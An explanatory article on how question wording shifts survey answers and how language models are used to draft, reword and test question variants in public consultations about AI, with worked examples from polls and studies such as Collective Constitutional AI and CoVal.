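# Using language models to write question variants for public input on AI

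## Why question wording matters when the public is asked about AI

Governments, companies and researchers consult the public about artificial intelligence (AI) through surveys, votes and deliberative meetings. A consultation is a public input process when its organisers intend the results to guide how AI systems behave or how institutions govern them. People's answers can shift with the wording of a question, so organisers who use only one wording may report its effect as the public's view. One remedy is to put many wordings of the same question to different people and see which results hold across them. A language model, the text-generating software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write those wordings in bulk.

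In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on public attitudes to AI, drawing on a database of 1,872 survey items from 218 studies. One purpose they list for such research is to give the people whom AI affects a voice in its development and governance. They warn that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing, and that researchers have done little to test whether their questions measure what they are supposed to measure.

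### The basic terms

In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked some Americans whether they supported or opposed pausing "some kinds of AI development" for six months. This question can serve as the example throughout.

- A *frame* is the set of considerations that a wording brings forward when it presents an issue. An opening sentence about grave risks to society puts danger in the frame.
- A *variant* is any alternative wording of a question. A version one word shorter is already a variant.
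- A *paraphrase* is a variant that aims to keep both the meaning and the emphasis of the original: "Do you favour or oppose halting certain AI work for six months?"
- A *reframing* is a variant about the same choice that stresses different considerations, such as the pause question with a sentence in front of it about medical research that a pause would delay.
- A *polarity reversal* is a variant about the opposite of the original proposal, so that "yes" becomes "no": "Should developers be free to continue all kinds of AI work over the next six months?"
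- *Designer bias* is the effect that the question writer's choices have on the results. A writer who worries about AI might cite the people who want a pause, leave out their critics, and get more support for it.
- A *frame-robust result* is a finding about opinion that holds across a stated set of variants, within a stated tolerance. An example would be support for the pause that stays within five percentage points of 60% under each of ten listed wordings.

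Designer bias involves more than vocabulary. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, a review Kalton and Schuman presented to the Royal Statistical Society in 1981, covers other choices that affect answers: whether to offer a middle option, how to treat "don't know", whether to state both sides, and how to order the options and the questions.

### Forbidding, allowing and welfare

The standard way to measure a wording effect is a split-ballot experiment, in which the researcher divides a sample at random, gives each part a different wording, and compares the answers. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the wording. The practice is old; George Gallup routinely built such tests into his polls, according to Gallup, the company he founded.

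In the best-known example, from 1941, Donald Rugg asked one random half of a sample whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them (described by Frankovic in *Forbid Or Allow?*). The two questions are nominally opposites, a change in wording called a polarity reversal, but 75% would "not allow" the speeches and only 54% would "forbid" them. Rugg's explanation, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, was that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent. Frankovic adds another possibility, that people without strong views endorse neither verb and so answer "no" to whichever question they get. *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (2010) is consistent with both explanations, since it describes respondents as more likely to answer "no" than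 "yes" to questions containing "forbid".

Researchers have since found the asymmetry in West Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand, but it does not always appear. In 1989 the General Social Survey, a large American survey, tested the same pair of verbs on two topics. In the first test, 19% of respondents would forbid marriage between black and white people, while 32% would not allow it. For a speech by an admitted communist, the figures were 34% and 35%. Frankovic thinks, from experience running polls at CBS News, that double-digit gaps are the exception.

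The choice between "forbid" and "allow" also arises in official votes. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* gives the example of a 2018 referendum in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen on covering the face in public. Voters knew it as a vote on a ban, but the authorities could equally have presented it as a vote on permission. In the article's three experiments, a total of 655 participants read arguments for and against things such as genetically modified organisms and barbecues in public parks. Those who considered whether to forbid the thing changed their minds more than those who considered whether to allow it, mostly away from their starting view. At least one of the samples consisted of students, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the general public. If it does, question wording can also influence how participants in a deliberation weigh the arguments before they answer.

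The second classic case involves a change of noun. Smith, in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (1987), used the General Social Survey's questions on public spending. In 1985, 64.7% of respondents asked about "assistance to the poor" said the country spent too little on it, compared with 19.3% of those asked about "welfare". Smith then collected comparable questions from other polling organisations, going back to 1968, and found an average gap of 39 points.

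Smith also looked for the reason for the difference. His results did not support a popular explanation, that "welfare" was a code word for race, because answers about "welfare" tracked racial attitudes no more closely than answers about "the poor". In 1984 the average association with 20 questions on race was 0.228 for "welfare" and 0.237 for "poor", on a measure called gamma that runs from −1 to 1. The two questions differed more in how their answers related to attitudes to tax. People who opposed more spending on welfare tended to think their own taxes too high, whereas people who opposed more spending on the poor were slightly less likely to think so. The tax link for "welfare" was absent in 1985, but Smith found it in four of six surveys. He concluded that "welfare" raises a second concern, about waste and perhaps bureaucracy, that "the poor" mostly does not.

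A writer who swapped one phrase for the other might well have thought of it as a paraphrase, but it effectively reframed the question, and only people's answers made this visible. Smith also pointed out that a politician who saw only the "welfare" figures might cut programmes in the belief that nobody wanted them, while an administrator who saw only the figures for "the poor" might think the same programmes popular. He advised measuring the same opinion in several ways.

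### The pause polls of 2023

Question wording has also been tested in surveys about AI, most fully on a proposed pause in development. In March 2023 an open letter called on researchers to stop developing certain large AI systems for at least six months. On 3 April YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults about the idea. The question began by saying that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter and that they feared "profound risks to society and humanity", and 69% of respondents supported a pause. Critics pointed out that the question was one-sided, so a few days later YouGov ran a split-ballot test with 1,000 adult citizens. It compared three wordings: the question alone, the original, and the original plus a sentence giving the view of critics who thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened useful research.

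Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, asked 2,444 people another version of the question on 14 April for the think tank Rethink Priorities. They referred to "some" technology leaders, where YouGov had given a number, and presented "other technology leaders" as disagreeing with them.

| Poll, April 2023 | What the question included | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
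| YouGov, 3 April | the letter and its fears | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | no arguments | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | the letter and its fears | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | the letter, its fears and the critics | 60% | 20% |
| Elsey and Moss, 14 April | leaders on both sides | 51% | 25% |

Only the three middle rows make up an experiment. YouGov concluded from them that wording had little effect, at least for the wordings it tried. That is a fair reading of a small test. With about 333 people per wording, the margin of error on the difference between any two wordings is roughly seven or eight points either way. The data rule out an effect as large as the one between "welfare" and "the poor", but not one of, say, eight points, which would matter in a close vote.

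In the other comparisons, the polls differed in more than wording. The same question drew 69% in the first poll and 61% in the second, a bigger gap than any between wordings. News of the letter was fresher during the first poll, on 3 April, and the second poll asked the question after a series about human extinction. One poll also covered all adults, while the other covered only adult citizens.

Elsey and Moss suggest that their more neutral text may explain their lower figure. It may partly explain it, but YouGov's own two-sided wording barely changed support, which is evidence against balance as the main cause. Elsey and Moss recruited their respondents from Prolific, an online pool of volunteers, and adjusted the answers statistically to match the US population. They also offered a neutral option, which 20% of people chose and which does not appear in YouGov's published figures. Without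 that option, some of those people would presumably have picked a side.

Comparisons across surveys are poor evidence about wording, because two surveys can get very different results from nearly identical questions. From another question in the same poll, Elsey and Moss estimated that 70% of Americans wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Monmouth University had asked a very similar question in January 2023 and got 55%.

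Still, more people supported the pause than opposed it under every version of the question, so that result is frame-robust. The claim that "about six in ten support a pause" holds across YouGov's three wordings but not once Elsey and Moss's version is included. The tolerance needs stating because whether a result counts as frame-robust can depend on it.

### Other tests on AI, from no effect to large ones

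Some changes of wording have made no detectable difference. In a survey of 2,000 Americans for a 2019 report, researchers varied whether people judged "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots". According to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*, the choice of term had no significant effect on agreement that the technology needs careful management (p = 0.146), and the average answers were within a tenth of a scale point of each other. This result deserves some caution, because 82% of Americans agreed with the statement, which left little room for the wording to change the answers. Specifying 10 years, 20 years, 50 years or no period also made no detectable difference to answers about whether AI would create or destroy jobs. In a separate test, the same survey varied the term between "AI", "automation", "machine learning" and "robotics" when asking which of ten products involve the technology.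 The term changed the answers for nine of the ten products, which suggests that it affected what people pictured without necessarily changing what they wanted done.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a favourable paragraph about AI and the environment, an unfavourable one, or nothing. The favourable paragraph described energy savings in buildings, and the unfavourable one compared AI's electricity use to that of whole countries. Participants then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100. The group that read nothing gave an average rating of 8.5. The favourable paragraph raised the average by 20.5 points, and the unfavourable one lowered it by 29.4.

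These effects are large, but the treatment was a paragraph of facts, and the two paragraphs differed in subject as well as tone. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the briefing material accompanying a question than about the question itself. The effects on policy views were also smaller. On the same 200-point range, the unfavourable text raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points. The favourable text lowered it by 4.2 points, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Value questions about AI tend to resemble the regulation item more than the factual one, so organisers should not routinely expect shifts of 20 or 30 points.

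*What Do People Really Think About AI?*, a 2026 newsletter post by Second Raven, offers a possible reason why answers to questions about AI depend on framing. In October 2025, Second Raven asked 500 US adults a question from the pollster Ipsos, whether they agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had been thinking of. Among people who had considered only effects on individuals, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among those who had also considered society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. These frames were not randomly assigned, and people who think of society when they hear "AI" probably differ from the rest in other ways, so the gap does not measure a wording effect. But it suggests how reframing a question could change answers. A question that mentions jobs or privacy might prompt in everyone the thoughts that about a third of people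 had unprompted.

### Why many wordings, and why a language model

Organisers cannot easily tell in advance which questions need testing. YouGov, writing about its experiments in Britain, suggests that firmly held opinions should in theory be harder to move by wording. That would make opinions on AI easy to move, since Elsey and Moss worry that the topic is new enough to most people for polls to collect "pseudo-opinions", and about a fifth of YouGov's respondents took no side on the pause. Yet rewording hardly changed the pause figures. The kind of rewording is not a reliable guide either. Swapping nouns produced a gap of 45 points for welfare and next to nothing for robots, and swapping the same two verbs changed the results on marriage but not on a communist's speech. Because these effects are so hard to predict, it is sensible to test questions, using more than the two or three wordings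 that most experiments include.

People rarely test several wordings of a question, partly because writing good variants is slow. A language model can cheaply draft fifty in minutes, including ten paraphrases, ten versions that stress jobs, ten that stress safety, and a reversal of each. It may also suggest framings that the organisers would not have thought of, which helps because designers have trouble seeing their own blind spots. Recruiting enough people to answer the variants is still as expensive as before.

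Leaving the writing of question variants entirely to language models raises two problems. First, language models are sensitive to wording, and so are simulated respondents (models prompted to answer a survey as a described person would), so neither can be relied on as a neutral test of whether two questions are equivalent. Second, a model tends to frame questions in particular ways, which can give all its variants the same bias. This bias would replace the human designer's, and averaging over the variants would not remove it.

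## How language models already supply material in public input on AI

Organisations that consult the public about AI already use language models to write some of what participants see. Models have written answers for people to compare, drafted interview questions and reworded what people said. One early process, from 2023, used statements that people wrote, so it gives a sense of how much an organiser's text can matter even when no model helped write it.

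### Seed statements in Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which organises public consultations on AI, asked 1,002 US adults what rules a chatbot should follow. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* how they turned the answers into a "constitution", a list of principles that developers train a model to follow.

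Participants used a version of Polis, a website on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add statements for others to vote on. The researchers supplied 21 *seed statements* so that the first participants would have something to vote on before participants added their own. Seven drew directly on the constitution that Anthropic already used for Claude. The researchers came up with the others, some deliberately contentious, such as one that would have the AI put the needs of marginalised communities first.

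Participants contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything offensive or irrelevant. The researchers sorted voters into two groups by how they had voted, then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share who agreed with it in one group by the estimated share in the other. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, equivalent to about 85% agreement in each group (0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72). After merging and rephrasing the statements, they had a "Public" constitution of 75 principles.

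Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that the seeds made a material difference, because there were 275 statements and only the first few voters were more likely than others to see the seeds. The lists in their appendix allow a rough check of this. Nine of the 21 seeds reappear in the Public constitution, some nearly word for word and others merged with participants' statements. Five of those nine are among the seven seeds that drew on Anthropic's constitution. One principle from Anthropic's constitution, "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive", became a seed and then appeared in the Public constitution in exactly the same words.

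That doesn't refute the argument, because the seeds still had to win votes. The median statement scored 0.70, just under the cut-off, so slightly fewer than half of all statements passed, and the seeds passed at about the same rate (nine out of 21). None of the eight seeds the researchers had tagged as potentially controversial passed, which suggests that participants were not approving whatever they saw. The public might well have proposed a rule against endorsing torture without any help.

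However, votes cannot show what participants would have written without the seeds. In the researchers' pilots without seeds, participants were often confused and proposed statements outside the scope of the process. The seeds were meant to change what people wrote, and apparently they did. Their influence could also have spread beyond the first few voters. Participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding one, so the earliest participants voted on every seed before writing anything, and later participants read what those people had written.

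The seeds probably had a modest effect on which ideas were selected and a larger one on how people phrased them. Phrasing matters because the cut-off is so close to the median. If a statement's wording lowered agreement from 86% to 83% in each group, its score would fall from 0.74 to 0.69 and it would drop out of the constitution.

The process also made it unclear who had written the statements. Participants read in the instructions that the rules came from "people like you", although researchers had written the first 21. The paper's two examples of "conflicting public statements", one favouring the common good and the other individual liberty, are both seed statements, so the public was disagreeing over statements that researchers had written.

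Rephrasing by hand caused a further shift in meaning. One participant wrote "Never sexually harass", which the researchers expanded into a full sentence for the vote. The corresponding principle in the constitution favours the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users". A rule about conduct had become one about how users perceive it. The researchers were trying to change as little as possible, so language models are not the only source of small shifts like this.

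Anthropic later took a different form of outside advice on Claude's constitution. More than a dozen external reviewers, including two Harvard law teachers, commented on the 84-page version it published in January 2026, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). One of them, Jonathan Zittrain, noted that Anthropic does not claim that the document flows "from the governed".

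### Model-written answers in OpenAI's study

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a study in which people judged examples of a chatbot's behaviour instead of general rules. The company wanted to compare public views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States.

1. OpenAI selected synthetic prompts, meaning requests from an imagined user. They concerned parts of the Model Spec on which people could reasonably disagree.
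2. For each prompt, OpenAI generated three answers to cover different realistic opinions about the best reply, and added a fourth from its model GPT-4o.
3. Each participant ranked the four answers, explained the ranking, rated some ready-made criteria for a good answer and could write new ones. Participants did this for between five and 20 prompts.
4. A reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time.
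5. Where they disagreed, the researchers looked for changes to the Model Spec that would fit people's views better. In one version of this step a researcher proposed the changes, and in another a model did. OpenAI adopted some of them.

OpenAI lists as a limitation of the study that the prompts it had selected in advance "shaped the feedback". The answers shaped it too. A ranking shows which of four answers a person likes best, but someone who finds all four too cautious will still rank one first. The 80% figure therefore describes agreement about the order of four model-written answers, and a different four might have produced a different figure.

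Participants could object in their written explanations, which the researchers read when drafting changes. But OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals to check whether it had understood them correctly. The gaps between the public's views and the Model Spec were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, where it matters a lot which opinions a model treats as realistic.

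### How CoVal generated viewpoints and rewrote criteria

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (January 2026) released a dataset of criteria from the same study and explained in more detail how they produced the answers. They had a model generate different views of the ideal answer to a prompt, had a model write answers simulating those views, and picked four of the answers at random. The earlier account differs slightly, describing three answers plus one from GPT-4o, but in both accounts models wrote every answer that participants ranked.

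Generating the viewpoints first is sensible because a model asked only for four answers may produce four versions of much the same one. A list of viewpoints makes the answers more likely to differ in their values. But a viewpoint missing from the list cannot appear in any answer, and since models tend to frame issues in particular ways, the gaps may well be similar from one prompt to the next.

After ranking the answers, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria, but nobody else saw these. On Polis, by contrast, other people voted on a participant's statement.

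This difference affects the scores. Hitzig and colleagues weight each criterion by its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. An average prompt had about 17 participants. If all 17 rated one of the organisers' ready-made criteria, it counted about twice as much as a participant's criterion with the same average rating, which had only one rater. There is a case for this weighting, because a criterion that 17 people have rated rests on better evidence. But the participants' criteria had only one rater each because of how the organisers set up the study. The researchers acknowledge that ready-made criteria may anchor people's responses or miss concerns specific to a prompt.

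The dataset comes in two versions. The "full" version keeps every usable criterion, typos included, and averages about 15 per prompt. The "core" version has at most four. To make the core version, the researchers used language models and human review to rewrite every criterion so that it had a positive weight, merge those that seemed to repeat one another, and select the highest-rated ones that were compatible.

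A published example shows how this can change emphasis. The prompt was whether a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, would help the US economy. One criterion in the full version was that the answer should raise the possibility that such a payment "reduces work incentives" and treat this as "a serious consideration". Another suggested a payment large enough to prevent starvation but too small to live on comfortably, so that people would still have a reason to find work. The core version, which seems to combine the two, calls for a discussion of "work-incentive effects", including how subsistence-level designs "can preserve incentives".

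The rewrite reframes the first criterion, though it may have been meant as a paraphrase. It turns the worry into a neutral topic and spells out only the reassuring effect. An answer could satisfy the new text by saying that a modest payment would keep people working, without treating the loss of incentives as serious.

Giving every criterion a positive weight also turns some of them into their opposites. In the same example, participants, on average, negatively rated an answer that "hints that those less-well off are lazy", and the core version says not to imply this. Participants rated only the original text, and even a reversal that looks harmless can change people's answers, as it did with "forbid" and "allow".

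The shift is stronger in another example, about a manager who wants to avoid hiring women as leaders without getting sued. The full version says the answer should avoid endorsing or repeating sexist stereotypes, while the core version says it should challenge them. A reply that declined to help without addressing the stereotypes would meet the first criterion but fail the second. The core version may have merged the first criterion with a separate one that called for a clear moral objection. It omits another criterion, for a neutral tone that did not scold the user, although that criterion also had a positive average rating.

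Hitzig and colleagues offer some evidence that such changes did not matter much for scoring. In a second study, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. With either version of the criteria, the answer with the higher score won a little over 60% of individual comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The two versions put pairs of answers in the same order about 90% of the time.

This is reassuring for anyone who uses the criteria to compare answers like those. The test is weaker evidence on contested points, because all the answers to a prompt descended from one popular original and may have differed little where the rewriting had changed the emphasis. It also doesn't help someone who reads the core version as a summary of what people asked for, which is one of the uses its makers describe. The researchers also published the full version, without which nobody outside the company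 could have noticed the changes.

### Models that ask the questions

Anthropic has gone further by using a model to interview people. Its tool, Anthropic Interviewer, runs on Claude. Dataconomy's *Anthropic launches interviewer bot to quiz users on AI usage* (2025) reports that the model drafts questions based on the researchers' goals, and that researchers then review and refine them. Anthropic tested the tool in 1,250 interviews with professionals before using it on a much larger scale. The company says the findings help shape how it builds Claude, so the interviews are a form of public input as well as research.

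Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, covers interviews with 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries. The interviewer asked everyone the same list of questions and adapted its follow-up questions to their answers. One question on the list was what AI would do for the person if they "could wave a magic wand". Many people began by talking about productivity. When the interviewer asked why they wanted this, other priorities came up, such as more time with family. Claude then assigned each person to a single category. The largest was "professional excellence", with 18.8%, while "time freedom" had 11.1%.

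Qualitative interviewers ordinarily ask what lies behind an answer, and this may well bring out something truer than the first reply. The follow-up question also reframes the topic by moving attention from work to the rest of life and assuming that a further purpose exists. If the interviews had stopped at the first reply, more people would presumably have been classified under "professional excellence". How many more is unknown, because no comparison group went without the follow-up question. The model also adapted its wording to what each person had said, so the variation cannot serve as a wording experiment either.

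In a newer process, the model also speaks for the participant. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, built agents that interview a person about AI policy and then represent that person in a discussion with other agents (*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*). A separate agent writes the resulting policy. In their study, 746 people divided a budget between four priorities on a topic such as AI and privacy. Each person tried three processes: having an agent represent them, joining the discussion themselves, and giving their views to a single model that wrote the policy alone.

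Most people preferred to take part themselves, but they liked the agents better than the single model. Even in the direct discussion, the other four speakers were language models playing invented people, so a language model wrote every argument a participant could respond to.

Anthis and colleagues also examined how an agent's instructions affect the outcome. They ran 5,947 discussions with simulated people and randomly varied six features of the agents. They measured influence by how much the budget a simulated person had wanted overlapped with the one the group chose, from 0 for no overlap to 100 for identical budgets. Someone who wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10, in a group that chose 25 for each priority, would score 80.

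Agents had more influence when they spoke later in the discussion, or when their instructions told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences in numbers. Of the five underlying models, Claude Opus 5 was the most influential and Mistral Large the least. Telling agents to argue more or less analytically had no detectable effect. Because the people were simulated, the results are limited evidence of how strongly real participants would feel these differences, but they show that details of a prompt, which participants might never see, can shift the resulting policy.

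An earlier trial by the same team also used simulated people, in 1,000 discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents. The simulated people were so easily satisfied with the model-written policy drafts that every discussion ended at the first opportunity. The team then switched to budgets, because a fixed sum forces people to give something up. Apparently a model can easily write a statement that everyone will accept, at least when models also play the people accepting it. Such agreement may reflect how the statement was drafted more than what people think.

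### Gallup and the Global Dialogues

Other organisations put most of their effort into the questions. In 2026 Gallup partnered with Microsoft to add questions about AI to its World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, describe how the company tested drafts in November and December 2025 through 48 cognitive interviews in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. In a cognitive interview, an interviewer explores how a person understands a question and arrives at an answer.

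The interviews led Gallup to change the questions a good deal. Gallup tried several definitions of AI and found that an abstract one, about computers doing things that usually require human thinking, confused people more than it helped. The final definition describes common uses and names specific tools. Gallup also dropped a question about whether AI made people feel "more hopeful or more worried". People had plenty to say, but many rejected the choice. One participant in India called herself "70% hopeful and 30% worried", and others wanted to separate their own prospects from everyone else's. The final survey has separate yes/no questions about different feelings.

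A simulated respondent might have picked "hopeful" or "worried" without flagging a problem, and a model asked to paraphrase the question would probably have kept the forced choice in every version. Cognitive interviews can catch that kind of flaw, but interviews with 48 people in four countries cannot show how much a change in wording would change the percentage of people who choose each answer. The definition also names different tools from country to country, which makes it easier to understand, but some differences between countries could come from those examples. Lau and Nugroho say that Gallup will watch whether the definition produces comparable answers.

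The Global Dialogues are a series of online consultations that the Collective Intelligence Project runs with Prolific and the discussion platform Remesh. According to the project's *Global Dialogues*, some questions repeat in every round to track change, some present scenarios, and some come from partners such as AI companies, governments and civil society groups. The organisers help partners design their questions and invite them to ask about their "current pet hypotheses". Partners' questions bring in more points of view than one organiser would have, but each question may also reflect how that partner frames the issue.

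The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* covers seven rounds in 2025, which involved more than 6,000 people in 70 countries and used an "AI-enabled" interface for the discussions. It also shows how wording can change after people have answered. The summary states that one in three people believe their AI might be conscious, while the report later says that 36.3% have felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. If the summary's claim is based on that figure, it presents a feeling as a belief and omits the part about emotions, which could account for much of the 36.3%.

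### Whether anyone varied the wording

None of these organisations reports a split-ballot test of its wording. Gallup compared definitions of AI, but only in interviews before the survey. Anthis and colleagues randomly varied the agents' instructions, but only with simulated people, and did not reword the question participants answered. Collective Constitutional AI used both positively and negatively phrased seed statements, but they expressed different rules. It is unclear which published results would hold if the questions were framed differently.

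Some of the reasons are practical. The Global Dialogues need the same wording in every round to show trends in their repeated questions, although a random subset of participants in each round could still receive a second version. OpenAI had only about 17 participants per prompt, so testing two sets of answers would have left eight or nine people for each. That is too few to detect an effect on a single prompt, but probably enough to estimate the average effect over the study's nearly 1,000 prompts. A model could have written the second set of answers at little cost.

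## Generating variants of a value question

When a language model writes the variants, organisers do most of their work in deciding what it should write and which results to keep. They first decide what every variant must have in common and which kinds of variant they want. Then they prompt the model, remove duplicates and select the set that people will answer.

Most of the procedures described here come from research on language models. The researchers wanted many wordings of a question to train a model or to test how consistent its answers were, and they did not try those wordings on the public. Their methods are still useful for surveys, although some of the sentences they produced would confuse respondents.

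### What every variant must keep

Organisers might ask the public, "Should AI assistants give their own view on contested political questions, or only set out the main positions?" Before prompting a model for variants, they can write down what must stay the same in every variant.

- **The choice.** People choose between assistants that give a view and assistants that only set out the main positions. An assistant that does both counts as giving a view.
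- **The conditions.** The question is about AI assistants in general and about contested political questions only. It leaves open whether the user has asked for a view.
- **The answer options.** These are "Give their own view", "Only set out the main positions" and "Don't know", in that order.

Writing the list can expose gaps in the original question. For example, someone who thinks AI assistants should refuse to discuss politics has no suitable answer here. The organisers should resolve such gaps before asking a model for variants, because the model will probably copy them into every variant.

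A prompt that asks a model to rewrite a survey question should include the answer options. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions from the Pew Research Center's American surveys to make training data for models. Some of the question stems (the part before the options) were incomplete without the options. For example, a stem might read "Over the next ten years, AI will make political debate", followed by the options "better" and "worse". When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, one incomplete stem without its options, it misread the question and wrote five versions that didn't fit the original options. When they included the options, it wrote five usable versions. The researchers chose this single case to explain their prompt, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs, but including the options takes almost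 no effort.

### Asking for paraphrases

The simplest method is to ask for many paraphrases and sample from them. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) did this in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* with seven value statements from Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice service. For each statement, they asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, for 20 paraphrases five times, using a different random seed each time. They then removed blank lines and duplicates from the 100 results and drew 50 at random.

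The paper's prompt asked for paraphrases without saying what to preserve, and the paper describes no check on meaning. One of the original statements was "Someone who is not guilty has nothing to fear from state security measures." One paraphrase called this person "clean-handed", an odd phrase that sounds like praise. Another said that a person who has committed no crime "does not need to be anxious". The original seems to be a claim about what the state will do, while this version could be advice about how to feel, and a respondent might accept one and reject the other. Meta's small Llama model answered "no" to a paraphrase about fear and "yes" to the one about anxiety. This is a reason to read paraphrases closely before using them, though it doesn't show that people would also answer the two differently.

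Liu and colleagues built more control into their procedure.

1. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol the question and its options and asked for versions with the same meaning but different sentence structures. They told it to rewrite only the question, so that the options would still be natural answers.
2. They used a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to convert each paraphrase and the original into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents a text's content. They compared the two lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated texts, and dropped any paraphrase below 0.80.
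3. They showed Qwen3-8B each remaining paraphrase with the options and asked whether the options made sense as answers, yes or no.
4. They kept up to five paraphrases per question. For four questions, fewer than five passed, so they wrote the missing ones themselves.
5. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol for synonyms of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in each paraphrase and swapped them in. They applied the 0.80 cut-off again and kept up to 20 of these versions, choosing those most similar to the original question.

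The procedure produced 25 variants per question. The first four steps would suit a survey, but the fifth would not, because the researchers requested synonyms for each word using its part of speech but not the sentence around it. "Please select the statement" became "Please elect the statement", and in another variant respondents would have to choose the remark that reflects "your particular standpoints". Such sentences may be harmless in training data, but survey respondents would find them hard to read. An organiser who copied the procedure would probably keep the five paraphrases and discard most of the rest.

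### Changing only the grammar

A free paraphrase usually changes several things at once, so if people answer two paraphrases differently, the organisers cannot tell whether the verb, the word order or the length made the difference. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) changed one grammatical feature at a time. They had Qwen3-8B rewrite each of 239 policy statements from online voting advice tools in four ways. The examples below use an invented statement, "AI companies should test new models before release."

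| Rewrite | Illustration | Valid rewrites of the 239 statements |
|---|---|---|
| Passive voice | New models should be tested by AI companies before release. | 194 |
| "It is … that" | It is new models that AI companies should test before release. | 236 |
| "What … is" | What AI companies should test before release is new models. | 238 |
| Verb turned into a noun | AI companies should carry out tests on new models before release. | 122 |

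Each prompt specified one kind of rewrite and listed what had to stay the same, including names, numbers, negation and modal verbs such as "should". It also allowed the model to mark a rewrite as "not applicable". Without that option, a model asked for an impossible rewrite might well produce a bad one. The researchers then checked every result by hand.

Huang, Padó and Weeber class all four rewrites as preserving meaning, but accept that small changes in meaning may remain. The middle two change the emphasis. "It is new models that AI companies should test" suggests a contrast with something else, perhaps older models, so it is not strictly a paraphrase. Few survey writers would use such a sentence, so the format of the prompt is more useful to them than these constructions. The format would work equally well with an instruction such as "replace only the main verb".

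### Reversing the proposal

Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, reversed questions to see whether language models treat demographic groups differently under positive and negative wording. One of their sources was a set of 9,450 yes/no decisions, such as whether an insurer should approve a claim. They asked a Llama model to judge whether a question was positive or negative, rewrite it with the opposite polarity while keeping its core meaning and topic, and label the result. For example, a question about whether a claim should "be approved" became one about whether it should "be rejected."

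Labelling the original first helps catch misclassified questions. The set was supposed to contain only positive questions, but the researchers found 270 negative ones. In a survey, an analyst who missed a negative question would count its "yes" answers on the wrong side.

To limit errors, the researchers changed only the final question in each case and checked the results by hand. This keeps the facts constant, but reasons to answer "yes" to the original question can become reasons to answer "no" to the reversed one. In the insurance case, the claimant is a longstanding customer and her policy covers the damage, which are reasons to say "yes" to approving the claim and "no" to rejecting it. A consultation question that opens with arguments would have the same problem. If most people said "no" to the reversed version, the cause could be the arguments, the change of verb or both.

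Many questions have no clear opposite. In a second source, a collection of harmful prompts, Lim and colleagues found that only 52 of 95 prompts about stereotypes allowed a meaningful reversal. Some of those 52 reversals changed more than the polarity. A question about why men are "logical" became one about why women are "emotional", which swaps both the trait and the group. That suits a study of stereotypes, where the two claims go together, but not a survey. For example, "Should companies decide what AI assistants may say about politics?" is not the reverse of the same question about governments, because a person could answer "no" to both.

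### One question in several wordings

The table applies these types to the question about political views. All the variants are illustrations and come from no actual survey.

| Type | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Original | Should AI assistants give their own view on contested political questions, or only set out the main positions? |
| Paraphrase | When a political question is contested, should AI assistants offer their own view or only describe the main positions? |
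| Yes/no form, needed for the reversal | Should AI assistants give their own view on contested political questions, rather than only set out the main positions? |
| Polarity reversal | Should AI assistants only set out the main positions on contested political questions, rather than give their own view? |
| Reframing: user choice | People can choose which AI assistant to use and what to ask it. *(The original question follows.)* |
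| Reframing: elections | Some people may consult an AI assistant before they vote. *(The original question follows.)* |
| Reframing: candour | An AI assistant may favour one side of an issue without saying so. *(The original question follows.)* |
| Accidental change | Should AI assistants give their own view on contested political questions when a user asks for it, or only set out the main positions? |

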